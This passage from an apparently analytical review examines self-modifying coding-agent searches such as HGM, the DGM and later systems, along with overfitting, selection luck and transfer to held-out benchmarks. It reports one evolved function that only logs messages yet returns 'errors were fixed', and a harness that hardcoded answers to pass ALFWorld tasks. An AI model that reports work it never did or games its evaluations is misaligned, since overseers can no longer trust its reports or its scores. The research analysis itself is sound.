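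The example also shows that the estimate can add little early on. An agent without children has only its own results, so HGM has no more information about B2's potential than the DGM would. The DGM would also pick B1 or B2 about two times in three, because their own scores are high. In practice, the two methods differ mostly in how soon they stop picking A.

### Separating expansion from evaluation

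The DGM immediately tests every new agent on at least ten tasks, even if it fails the first nine. HGM takes smaller steps, in which an agent either attempts one task (evaluation) or produces one child (expansion). HGM expands whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the tree, where N is the number of task attempts so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 attempts and about 55 after 800.

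To choose an agent for either purpose, HGM uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. It draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

Beta( τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures) )

and takes the agent with the highest draw. For evaluation the counts are the agent's own, and for expansion they are the totals for its clade. An agent with two passes in three attempts produces widely scattered draws and sometimes wins, whereas the draws for one with 40 passes in 60 stay close to 67%. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains of it, so the draws scatter less and less and the search settles on its leaders.

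The estimate is an average, although CMP is defined by a maximum. Wang and colleagues argue that strong agents receive more evaluations and so count for more in the average, which pulls it towards the score of the clade's best agent.

### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The theorem needs these assumptions:

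- Only the final agent's performance matters, with no reward along the way.
- Performance means the score on a fixed set of tasks, and trials are repeatable, so earlier tests do not affect later ones.
- The machine knows the utility function and has a finite, known budget.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit of budget.

In this setting, the Gödel machine receives a parent, its child and the remaining budget, and either accepts the child as the next parent or keeps the current one. After that, it can reach only agents that descend from the one it chose. The expected value of choosing an agent is therefore the expected value of what its clade will yield, which is its CMP. A machine that knew both agents' CMPs could match the Gödel machine's behavior by choosing the agent with the higher CMP and keeping the parent in a tie.

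The theorem gives little reason to expect HGM to work well in practice. It assumes the true CMP is known, but knowing it would mean already knowing how the rest of the search will turn out, which is the hard part. The theorem also assumes away two difficulties that Schmidhuber's original design accounted for, that a machine has only one life and that searching for proofs takes time.

### How large the mismatch is

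To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues found the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself, after each search had finished. They then correlated that score with the number each method uses to guide its search. For SICA and the DGM, this was the agent's own score. For HGM, it was the clade estimate, excluding the agent's own results and the whole branch that held the best descendant, so that the estimate did not include the result it was being compared with. The weighted columns give more weight to agents with more test results.

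| Search | Verified, weighted | Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score thus only weakly predicted how well its descendants did. The clade estimate is not clearly much better. Its unweighted advantage on Verified is small, and the formula works only for agents with at least two children, which probably leaves few data points in a tree of about 55 agents. Those points also overlap, because a parent and a grandparent often share the same best descendant.

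Noise could also explain the weak correlation. A score from ten tasks has a standard error of about 16 points, which would weaken the correlation even if coding skill and self-improvement skill were identical. Pooling results across a clade reduces this noise, so some of HGM's advantage may come from having more data per estimate. In that case, testing each agent on more tasks would achieve part of the same effect.

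### HGM against the DGM and SICA

Wang and colleagues ran all three searches from the same starting agent and gave each search 800 task attempts. In the Verified runs, GPT-5 wrote the self-edits and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. In the Polyglot runs, one size of Qwen3-Coder wrote the self-edits and another attempted the tasks.

| Search | Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
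| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM beats the DGM by two tasks on each benchmark. SICA's run on Verified failed after 360 attempts, when its prompts exceeded the model's context window. The saving in CPU-hours is large, but it is weak evidence for CMP, because HGM also runs its evaluations and expansions in parallel and starts a new one whenever a processor is free. A search that used the same scheduling but chose parents by their own scores would separate the effect of CMP from that of the scheduling.

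A later repeat suggests that the time saving is the more robust result. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which shares five of HGM's eight authors, ran each search three times on 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. HGM averaged 88.3% and the DGM 86.7%, a difference of one task, which is about the size of the variation between runs. In single runs with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the DGM solved one more task than HGM. With DeepSeek, HGM finished in 15.7 hours and the DGM in 43.2.

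Wang and colleagues also read the self-edits and highlight an agent that rewrote itself to carry out several modifications per instruction. This would change self-improvement itself, and a benchmark score might miss it. The code printed in their preprint is less impressive. One new function, meant to repair errors automatically, only logs messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module" and then returns a value that its description defines as "errors were fixed".

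### From Verified to Lite

In a larger run, HGM made 8,000 task attempts across all 500 Verified tasks, starting from an agent that had only a shell. The score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because the search had used all of those tasks, Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, on all 300 tasks and on the 207 that are not also in Verified.

| Agent and model | Lite, 207 unseen tasks | Lite, all 300 |
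|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

The most useful comparison is between the first and third rows, which use the same model. The evolved harness solved 11 more of the 207 unseen tasks, a gain of 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 points on Verified. Most of the improvement therefore carried over, although Lite and Verified draw on the same small group of Python projects.

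Wang and colleagues describe the last row as human-level performance, because SWE-agent, a harness designed by people, held first place among the officially checked entries. The result is a tie between two harnesses running different models. On the unseen tasks, HGM's agent is one task ahead, and in the 2025 preprint it was one task behind. The comparison also lacks a score for the starting harness with GPT-5, so it shows that the evolved harness works with a stronger model, but not how much it helps.

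The agent also reached 27.0% on SWE-bench-Live Lite, which uses more recent issues. The previous best entry scored 24.7%, but HGM's agent used a newer model, GPT-5.1 Codex mini.

### Better evidence for each edit

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps HGM's clade-based choice of parents but bases many of its edits on comparisons rather than on single failures. Liu and colleagues call the comparison of one agent's logs on two tasks reaction-norm mutation, and the comparison of two agents' logs on one task cross-lineage hybridisation. In hybridisation, if one agent solved the task, the other tries to work out what the first did differently and build that behaviour into its own code. The comparisons need tasks that several agents have attempted, so the search gives extra weight to tasks that an agent has already failed.

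The Mendel system gained only three more tasks than HGM on Verified, but its lead on Polyglot was much wider. On a 60-task subset, both started at 50.8%; HGM reached 77.9% and the Mendel system 93.2%. Each search had 200 task attempts and 24 new agents. Removing reaction-norm mutation lowered the Mendel system's score to 79.7%, and removing hybridisation lowered it to 74.6%. The harness evolved on Verified also worked with other models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45% of the Verified subset with the starting harness, 70% with HGM's and 75% with the Mendel system's.

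Both searches choose parents the same way, so the Polyglot gap must come from the edits and the choice of tasks. The gap is much larger than the two-task difference between HGM and the DGM. At least on Polyglot, better evidence for each edit seems to matter more than a better choice of parent. Liu and colleagues caution that they ran few repeats and only one budget, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

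### The same benchmark behind both scores

An obvious weakness of CMP as a measure of self-improvement is that it is calculated entirely from results on the benchmark it was supposed to improve on. Suppose one lineage learns a trick that passes the tests on a tenth of the tasks without fixing anything. Its descendants inherit the trick, the pooled score rises by up to ten points, and HGM gives the lineage more children. Leaked solutions would have the same effect. Pooling more results reduces random error, but not this kind of error.

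In experiments by Ren and colleagues, HGM's agents gained 28.3 points with DeepSeek on the 60 Pro tasks that guided the search. The same agents gained 1.3 and 0.7 points on subsets of Verified and Polyglot that the search had not used. The DGM's agents lost about a point on each subset.

Ren and colleagues also built ELITE, a system that does not use task results during the search. In each round, the current agent writes seven modifications of itself, reads the code of those that still run, and combines the compatible parts into one successor. ELITE scored 85.6% on the Pro tasks, slightly less than HGM, but gained 9.3 points on Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. When they kept the highest-scoring of the seven modifications instead of combining them, the Pro score rose to 91.7%, but the Verified and Polyglot scores fell. They ran that variant only once, but the result is what we would expect if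 selection by score adapts agents to the benchmark.

Defenders of CMP can correctly reply that choosing parents by their own scores has the same fault, and that the formula accepts any pass-or-fail result. A later system in University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) keeps the clade score but takes its results from a separate evaluator, which stays frozen while it scores the agents. An experimenter could also compute CMP on tasks from repositories that the agents never see. As Wang and colleagues used it, though, a high CMP shows that an agent's descendants do well on one benchmark, and the correlations above compare two sets of scores on that benchmark. The objection therefore largely holds for HGM's results, but not for the idea of judging agents by their successors.

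### Agents that build on their own code

Benchmarks unrelated to HGM also support that idea. In SWE-bench, every task starts from a codebase that people wrote and maintained, whereas a self-modifying agent works on code that it or its ancestors wrote and has to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reproduces that situation with 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps. Each step is a request with a time limit of two to four hours, and it starts from the code the agent left after the previous step. In one chain, the agent writes a Lua interpreter in Java and then updates it through successive versions of Lua, from 5.1 to 5.5. Hidden tests check each step, and most also re-test earlier behaviour. An agent solves a chain only if it passes every step.

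Claude Opus 5.5 did best of nine recent models, solving 18.5% of chains per attempt (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 25.7%) and 31.9% at least once in four attempts. Of the 69 chains, 38 were solved by none of the models. Version upgrades, such as the Lua chain, were the hardest group, and no model scored above 8.8% on that group. These chains are probably the closest to repeated self-editing, because the agent builds a system and then has to keep changing how that system behaves.

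Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Early mistakes may ruin later work, but differences in difficulty between chains or in ability between models would produce the same pattern. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps. If those passes had been independent, it would have completed only about 1% of eight-step chains, so its successes clearly cluster, though either explanation could account for this. To separate the explanations, Zeng and colleagues plan to start each step from a correct reference solution.

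*ChainSWE* (2026) links real bug fixes into chains of up to five and finds that success per bug falls by as much as 70% at the deepest positions. A few of those failures come from tests that check unstated requirements.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of damage from earlier steps. It contains 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent extends its own program to meet a new specification. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other languages, so an agent that built Python into every function has a lot to rewrite. GPT 5.5, the best of 15 models, met the new requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, but it also passed all the tests from earlier checkpoints at only 14.8%, so in nearly half of the cases where its new work was correct, at least one earlier test failed.

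The two measures can rank agents differently. Claude Opus 4.6 met the new requirements at 20.9% of checkpoints and GLM 5.1 at 13.8%, but both kept everything working at 9.7% of checkpoints. This is the kind of mismatch we would expect if the case for scoring agents by their successors is right, though these agents were not modifying themselves.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions, weighting each function's branching by the square root of its length. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-maintained Python repositories. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded as the code in those repositories. In one case Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

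Unlike the DGM and HGM, a chain does not let the agent return to a version from before a bad edit. A chain is therefore closer to the DGM variant without an archive, which gained only three points.

Untidy code also may not be what causes the failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated code, erosion fell by more than half, but the share of checkpoints at which everything worked also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A self-modifying agent that kept its harness tidy would not necessarily have better descendants.

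## The case that gains are extra attempts and overfitting

A search like the DGM's or HGM's attempts the same benchmark tasks repeatedly before anyone reports a score, and sceptics suspect that this repetition accounts for much of the gain. Given many tries, an agent will eventually solve some tasks it usually fails, and a search that keeps whatever scored best on a fixed list of tasks will adapt to that list. Either effect can raise the score without making the agent better at software work.

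This view suggests two tests. The first is whether the search beats a simple use of the same amount of computation, such as letting the unmodified agent try each task several times. The second is whether the evolved harness does better on held-out tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HGM, ran both tests on Terminal-Bench and found no advantage for evolved harnesses in either. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) had already reported that simple methods did about as well as elaborate ones at evolving programs in several domains.

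### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang and colleagues allowed each method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All the methods started from the same harness, which gave the model a shell and nothing else:

- Parallel sampling runs the unmodified agent five times on a task, independently, and submits one of the answers.
- Sequential refinement also leaves the harness alone, but each attempt improves on the previous answer using feedback.
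- Harness evolution edits one harness that all the tasks share. Between rounds, a meta-agent reads reports on the logs and rewrites the prompt, tools or control code.
- Harness scaling also edits the harness between attempts, but it keeps a separate harness for each task.

Harness evolution is the closest of the four to a self-modifying agent because only it produces something a later task could use. It follows an existing method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), with one component switched off. That component searches outside sources for harnesses that other people have tuned to the benchmark, and any it found would have counted as products of evolution.

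In the first setting the hidden tests were unavailable, so each system had to judge its own attempts. Parallel sampling scored 72.3% and harness evolution 67.4%, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the second setting the systems could use the tests during the search, and the gap in pass@1 widened, with parallel sampling at 82.0% and harness evolution at 69.7%.

Wang and colleagues also doubled the budget for Opus 4.6, the model on which harness evolution did best. All figures are percentages.

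| Method, with Claude Opus 4.6 | No tests, 5 attempts | No tests, 10 attempts | Tests, 5 attempts: pass@1 | Tests, 5 attempts: pass@5 | Tests, 10 attempts: pass@1 | Tests, 10 attempts: pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent, single attempt | 69.9 | 69.5 | 69.9 | – | 68.5 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 73.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 71.6 | 83.1 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 93.1 |
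| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 83.2 | 73.6 | 86.5 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 73.6 | 83.1 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 94.4 |

The 12-point gap in the second setting is misleading. Parallel sampling has access to the tests and can submit any answer that passes, so its pass@1 equals its pass@5. The evolved harness's pass@1 has no such advantage. Parallel sampling solves 82.0% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and harness evolution solves 79.0%. This three-point difference is small, and Wang and colleagues treat the similar gap on Opus 4.6 as within the variation between runs.

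Choosing an answer by the hidden tests is also impossible in deployment, because a developer who asks for a new feature has no hidden tests. The developer would have to use something like the first setting, where parallel sampling led by about five points and used five attempts per request.

A search, by contrast, has to be paid for only once. The DGM's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. At its price of about $350 for 60 tasks, the same money would buy roughly 3,800 attempts, or 19 at each of the 200 tasks behind its final score. Given 19 tries and the tests to choose among them, the starting agent would probably have solved far more than 20% of those tasks. But the money would have bought only patches for 200 old issues, whereas the DGM's harness solves half of the tasks with one attempt at each and remains available for other repositories. The matched-budget comparison is therefore a strong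 argument against using evolution to solve a fixed set of tasks, but a weaker one against using it to build a harness, provided that the harness works on new tasks.

### Results on tasks outside the search

In the third setting, Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final test. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With the doubled budget, Opus 4.6 fell from 63.3% to 63.0%.

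The individual edits were mostly sensible. The meta-agent told the agent to produce its output early, added a counter for the remaining turns, and blocked the agent from finishing while a required file was missing. The edits from harness scaling, which had to work on only one task at a time, recorded more specific facts, such as which version of the Coq proof assistant to install or which tokeniser setting gave the right count. Wang and colleagues concluded that a competent agent could discover most of this information within one attempt. Writing it into the harness saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, but the agent kept failing the same hard tasks.

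A flat average on 34 tasks does not rule out a small gain. If every attempt independently had a 63% chance of success, then with two runs per harness, the standard error of the difference between two harnesses would be about 8 points for one model and about 5 for the average of three models. The real uncertainty is smaller because both harnesses run the same tasks, some of which always pass or always fail. Even so, the comparison could easily have missed a true improvement of three or four points.

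The search was also short. Five attempts per task allow about five versions of a shared harness, and ten allow about ten, whereas the DGM made 80 self-edits. The result may also depend on the benchmark, Terminal-Bench, much of which is not repository work. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that these models can solve, in which case a better harness could add little. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that some published gains would vanish under a fair test, but it does not show that the DGM's would.

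### The luck of the best of 80

Selection can inflate a score even if no agent has adapted to anything. Suppose that a search produces 80 agents which are all equally good, each with a true resolve rate of 50%, and tests each one once on n tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), and the highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The best agent will therefore appear too good by about

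2.43 × √(0.25 / n)

| Tasks per agent | Standard error | Apparent lead of the best of 80 equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 16 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 9 points |

With 80 agents and 60 tasks, the experimenters would report about 66% for an agent whose true rate is 50%. This gap depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of agents. With 40 agents, it would still be about 14 points.

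The calculation assumes that agents have equal ability and independent errors, and neither is quite true in a real search. The errors are not independent because all the agents face the same tasks. If each task were either always solved or never solved, 80 equally able agents would all get the same score, so none could come out ahead by luck. In the earlier experiment on SWE-Bench Pro V2, about 65% of the variance came from differences between runs. If the same held here, the 16 points would shrink to about 13.

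Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that drops the assumption of equal ability. Let e be the standard deviation of the measurement error and s that of the agents' true abilities. The expected overstatement for the best of K candidates is

(1 − h) × √(s² + e²) × κ, with h = s² / (s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (2.43 for K = 80). If the 80 agents differ in true ability by a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the same as the noise on 60 tasks, the winner will appear about 22 points better than the average agent. Half of that lead is real. The more the candidates really differ, the larger the real share.

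Hu and Tang measured the effect by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic questions. When a loop chose its rewrites on 16 questions, its final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 others. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When loops with 16 questions started from an already competent instruction, the measured gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. These figures may not carry over to coding agents, because the experiments involved neither agents nor code, and an instruction offers far fewer ways to improve than a whole harness does. But most searches over coding harnesses have chosen their agents on 50 or 60 tasks, which is closer to 16 than to 256.

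Luck alone does not explain the DGM's result. If every agent's true success rate had stayed at the starting 20%, the best of 80 would have scored about 27% on 200 tasks, but the reported score was 50%. The same agent also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, even though no Polyglot results were used to select it, and luck on one benchmark does not carry over to another. Luck can still account for several points of the 30-point gain. It also makes the comparison between the full DGM and its variants less certain, because the 11-point advantage of self-editing is about as large as the errors calculated here.

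Repeating the winner's evaluation would remove most of this error, since a harness that scored well by luck is unlikely to do so again. It would not reveal overfitting, because a harness that has adapted to the benchmark scores well on those tasks every time.

### Splitting a gain into parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of a gain comes from extra computation and how much from adaptation to the benchmark. They built two further versions for each evolved harness. One is the starting harness with as much computation per task as the evolved harness uses, for example through ten attempts and a majority vote. The other is the evolved harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts removed. An analysis agent looks for the shortcuts, and a person checks its proposals. The gain then divides into three terms:

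- Test-time scaling: the score of the starting harness with extra computation, minus its normal score.
- Overfitting: the score of the evolved harness, minus its score without the shortcuts.
- Remainder: the score of the evolved harness without the shortcuts, minus the score of the starting harness with extra computation.

Since the audit can miss shortcuts, the overfitting term is a lower bound and the remainder an upper bound on real improvement.

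Of 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark, 21 had a statistically significant gain on the tasks used in the search. On average, overfitting made up 54% of the gain and test-time scaling 14%. In the most extreme case, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the search produced a 503-line program with a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. The program solved every search task without calling the language model.

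The audit found most of the overfitting on ALFWorld and a set of mathematics questions, and much less on SWE-bench Verified. Five of the seven combinations on SWE-bench Verified had a significant gain. Removing the shortcuts left 54% of the gain in one, 94% in another and 100% in the other three. In two of those three, the evolved harness still did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks, so these gains did not generalize even though the audit had found no shortcut. The two gains were also small, at 8.3 and 12.5 points on the search tasks, so luck may explain part of them. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, gained nothing on SWE-bench from evolving its own harness.

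*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a better harness lets an agent solve new tasks or only makes it more reliable on tasks it could already solve. It compares harnesses before and after optimisation at up to 128 attempts per task. On LawBench, a test that asks for the charges in Chinese criminal cases, the new harness raised the pass@1 of a small OpenAI model by 25.1 points, but at 64 attempts the advantage was only 3.0 points. The old harness had solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once, and the new one solved 49 of those and seven others. The old harness could therefore have achieved most of the same gains, but it would have needed many more attempts and some way of recognising a correct answer.

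The pattern was weaker where the agent could act and look things up. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, the original harness solved 82.5% of the hard tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and two optimised harnesses solved 88.9% and 92.1%. Software repair resembles AppWorld more than LawBench, since a coding agent also learns by running code. But Kim and colleagues did not test any repository tasks, so it is only a guess that the pattern would be weaker there too.

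### Held-out tasks that helped to select

Some published searches report gains on held-out tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports them for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including those with SWE-bench Verified. However, the method promotes an edit only if it doesn't lower the score on either the search tasks or the held-out tasks. The held-out tasks were therefore used to select edits, so a promoted harness could hardly have scored worse on them.

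Other researchers have since tested Self-Harness on tasks it could not use. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) tests both it and Meta-Harness, a search in which a coding agent reads earlier harnesses, scores and logs before proposing a new version. In half of the 24 combinations of harness and benchmark, the two methods scored below the starting harness, by about ten points in the worst case. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, HarnessLens, who had some interest in the baselines scoring poorly, but it agrees with the flat result on Terminal-Bench.

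### Gains in unfamiliar games

Wang and colleagues did find a setting in which editing the harness beat extra attempts. They suspected that Terminal-Bench left too little room for improvement, so they turned to long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback, using ARC-AGI-3 and EdgeBench. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public puzzle games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. In EdgeBench, the agent has 12 hours to write, submit and improve a program that plays a game such as NetHack.

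| Benchmark and model | Sequential refinement | Harness scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| EdgeBench games, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| EdgeBench games, GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

The ARC-AGI-3 gains are large, and the logs show that they came from programs the agents wrote. In one game, the agent must match small symbols that may be rotated or mirrored. An agent that could edit only its written notes misread the symbols and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When allowed to write tools, the same model wrote a short program to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions. In another game, Opus 4.8 wrote a search program that cut the last level from 133 actions to 20.

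These results refute the strongest sceptical view, that editing a harness never does more than extra attempts would. They are weaker evidence that agents improve in general, because the method was harness scaling, in which the agent built each harness for one game and Wang and colleagues scored it on that game. The ARC-AGI-3 budget also counted only actions in the game, not thinking or the agents' use of their own tools, which they ran between 130 and 200 times per game. The EdgeBench comparison is stricter, because the 12 hours included the time spent editing the harness. The gains there were smaller, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on two of the five games.

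A repository-level task has some of the same features, since an agent that spends days in an unfamiliar codebase could well benefit from tools written for that codebase. Live-SWE-agent's record reader was such a tool. But the benefit would again be limited to one repository.

### One harness for many kinds of task

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) offers the best response to the overfitting objection. The agent starts from a 49-line program with a shell, and the same model in the same harness both solves the tasks and edits the code. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks, then reads the complete logs and can make any changes to the code. The benchmarks include Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, as well as others that cover office documents, banking conversations and simulated phone apps.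 The agent never sees a training task twice, and none of the test tasks are used in training.

Two features of the design make overfitting less likely. First, a cap on added lines falls from 500 in the first round to 100 in the last. Xu introduced it after early runs without a cap had filled the harness with rules for individual tasks. Second, the procedure accepts any version that runs, instead of selecting by score, and then tests the fifth one. Its result is therefore not inflated by selecting a lucky score, as the best of 80 could be.

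Xu compared three harnesses on the held-out tasks: the starting one, the evolved one and one built by engineers (Codex for the GPT models, Claude Code for the GLM models).

| Model | Average, start → evolved | Change, with 95% interval | Engineers' harness | SWE-Bench Pro, start → evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% → 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.9% | 62.0% → 61.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mean of three runs | 55.7% → 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.6% | 51.0% → 58.3% |
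| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% → 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.3% | 58.0% → 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% → 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.8% | 51.0% → 34.0% |

The two stronger models did improve on unseen tasks, and matched the performance of professionally built harnesses. The weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, damaged itself by writing a function that deleted old parts of long conversations. The deletions removed information the agent needed, which made its runs longer. Luna wrongly treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

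Xu then ran the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five benchmarks that the search had not used. The average rose by 12.5 points, from 58.5% to 70.9%, but most of the gain came from one benchmark. On BrowseComp-Plus, which asks questions about a collection of 100,000 web pages, the starting harness often crashed because queries returned too much text. The evolved harness shortened this output, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

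Two of those four consist of repository-level tasks. The score on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified was 78% both before and after. On 53 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests in several programming languages, it rose from 62.3% to 67.9%, or three more tasks. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which was used in the search, rose by 7.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and hardly changed for the two GLM models. Codex, which engineers built, did no better, scoring 80% on Verified and matching the starting harness's 62.3% on DeepSWE.

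For GPT-5.6 Sol, Xu traces about 2.5 of the 5 points gained to runs that had crashed and 2.5 to runs that had exceeded the time limit. Runs that had ended normally with a wrong answer contributed nothing. The evolved harness helped by reducing crashes and timeouts, a useful and badly needed fix for a bare 49-line program. GLM-5.3 is an exception, with 3.3 of its 5.3 points coming from answers that had been wrong, though the interval for that figure runs from 0.1 to 6.6.

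Xu's study therefore rebuts much of the overfitting charge, since it shows that an agent can improve its own harness in ways that work on unseen tasks and on benchmarks it never trained on. The evidence is much weaker for repository-level tasks, where the clearest gain is on the benchmark used in the search. The study also doesn't rule out extra attempts as the source of the gains, because it includes no comparison with the starting harness at equal computation. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness made the agent review its finished work in a fresh conversation on every task from the three repository benchmarks, but letting the starting agent try each task twice might have helped as much.

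### From one repository benchmark to another

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer between repository benchmarks more directly. It runs four search methods on the same 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with the same model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and the same simple starting harness, then tests the resulting harnesses on all 113 DeepSWE tasks, with three runs each. The recovered column shows points gained on runs that had failed under the starting harness, and the lost column shows points lost on runs that had passed.

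| Method | DeepSWE score | Change | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 73.2% | – | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | −4.1 | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | +0.3 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| RRSI | 73.5% | +0.3 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | +3.2 | 13.0 | 9.7 |

All four methods recovered about the same number of failures, and the differences lie in what they broke. With p the starting success rate, r the share of failures that the new harness recovers and q the share of successes that it loses, the net change is

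Δ = (1 − p)r − pq

At p = 73.2%, there are almost three successes to lose for every failure to recover, so a harness improves the score only if q is less than about 37% of r. At p = 20%, where the DGM started, a harness improves the score as long as q is less than four times r. This helps explain why early systems with weak agents reported large gains, and why searches that start from strong agents often report none. Some of the gains and losses in both columns are ordinary variation, since a second run of the same harness would also gain some tasks and lose others.

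TransHarness restricts how the agent can rewrite its harness. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and writes a rule that gives advice in a particular situation, such as when the agent is about to change a test. It drops rules that would fire almost everywhere or whose advice depends on the solution to the original task. A gain of 3.2 points is only about four tasks, but Xia and colleagues also tested three models in two harnesses each, on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and scores rose in all 12 cases, by 1.1 to 7.9 points.

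The number of tasks used to derive the rules seems to matter a lot. The DeepSWE score fell by 3.2 points with rules from 25 tasks and by 2.4 with rules from 50, but rose by 1.2 with 75 and by 3.2 with all 100. Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, the DGM searched on 60, and SICA's search included 50 SWE-bench tasks, so some of the overfitting that sceptics have found may come from small search sets rather than from harness evolution itself.

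## The case for testing the act of improvement

In all the searches described so far, researchers judge self-modification indirectly, by counting how many bugs an agent fixes with the harness it has rewritten. Other researchers would rather score the rewriting itself. They argue that to find out whether an agent can improve agents, we should give it an agent to improve and measure how much better that agent becomes.

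Their complaint about issue-fixing benchmarks is reasonable. A GitHub issue describes the problem, and a maintainer has already shown that it can be fixed. An agent trying to improve a harness has neither advantage and must work out from logs why tasks fail, choose among many possible changes, and judge from noisy results whether a change helped. In the DGM, a separate model handled the first two of these. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), in which agents build the software used to develop other agents, extends the complaint to tests of very long tasks, since an agent that can work for a long time may still be unable to develop an AI system.

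The idea goes back at least to *Auto-Enhance* (Brown et al., 2024), which described a "meta-benchmark" in which one agent tries to raise the scores of others. In the paper's experiments, agents fixed bugs in harnesses, made other agents more resistant to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads), and made some progress on removing knowledge from a model.

### Changing the solution, the repository or the agent

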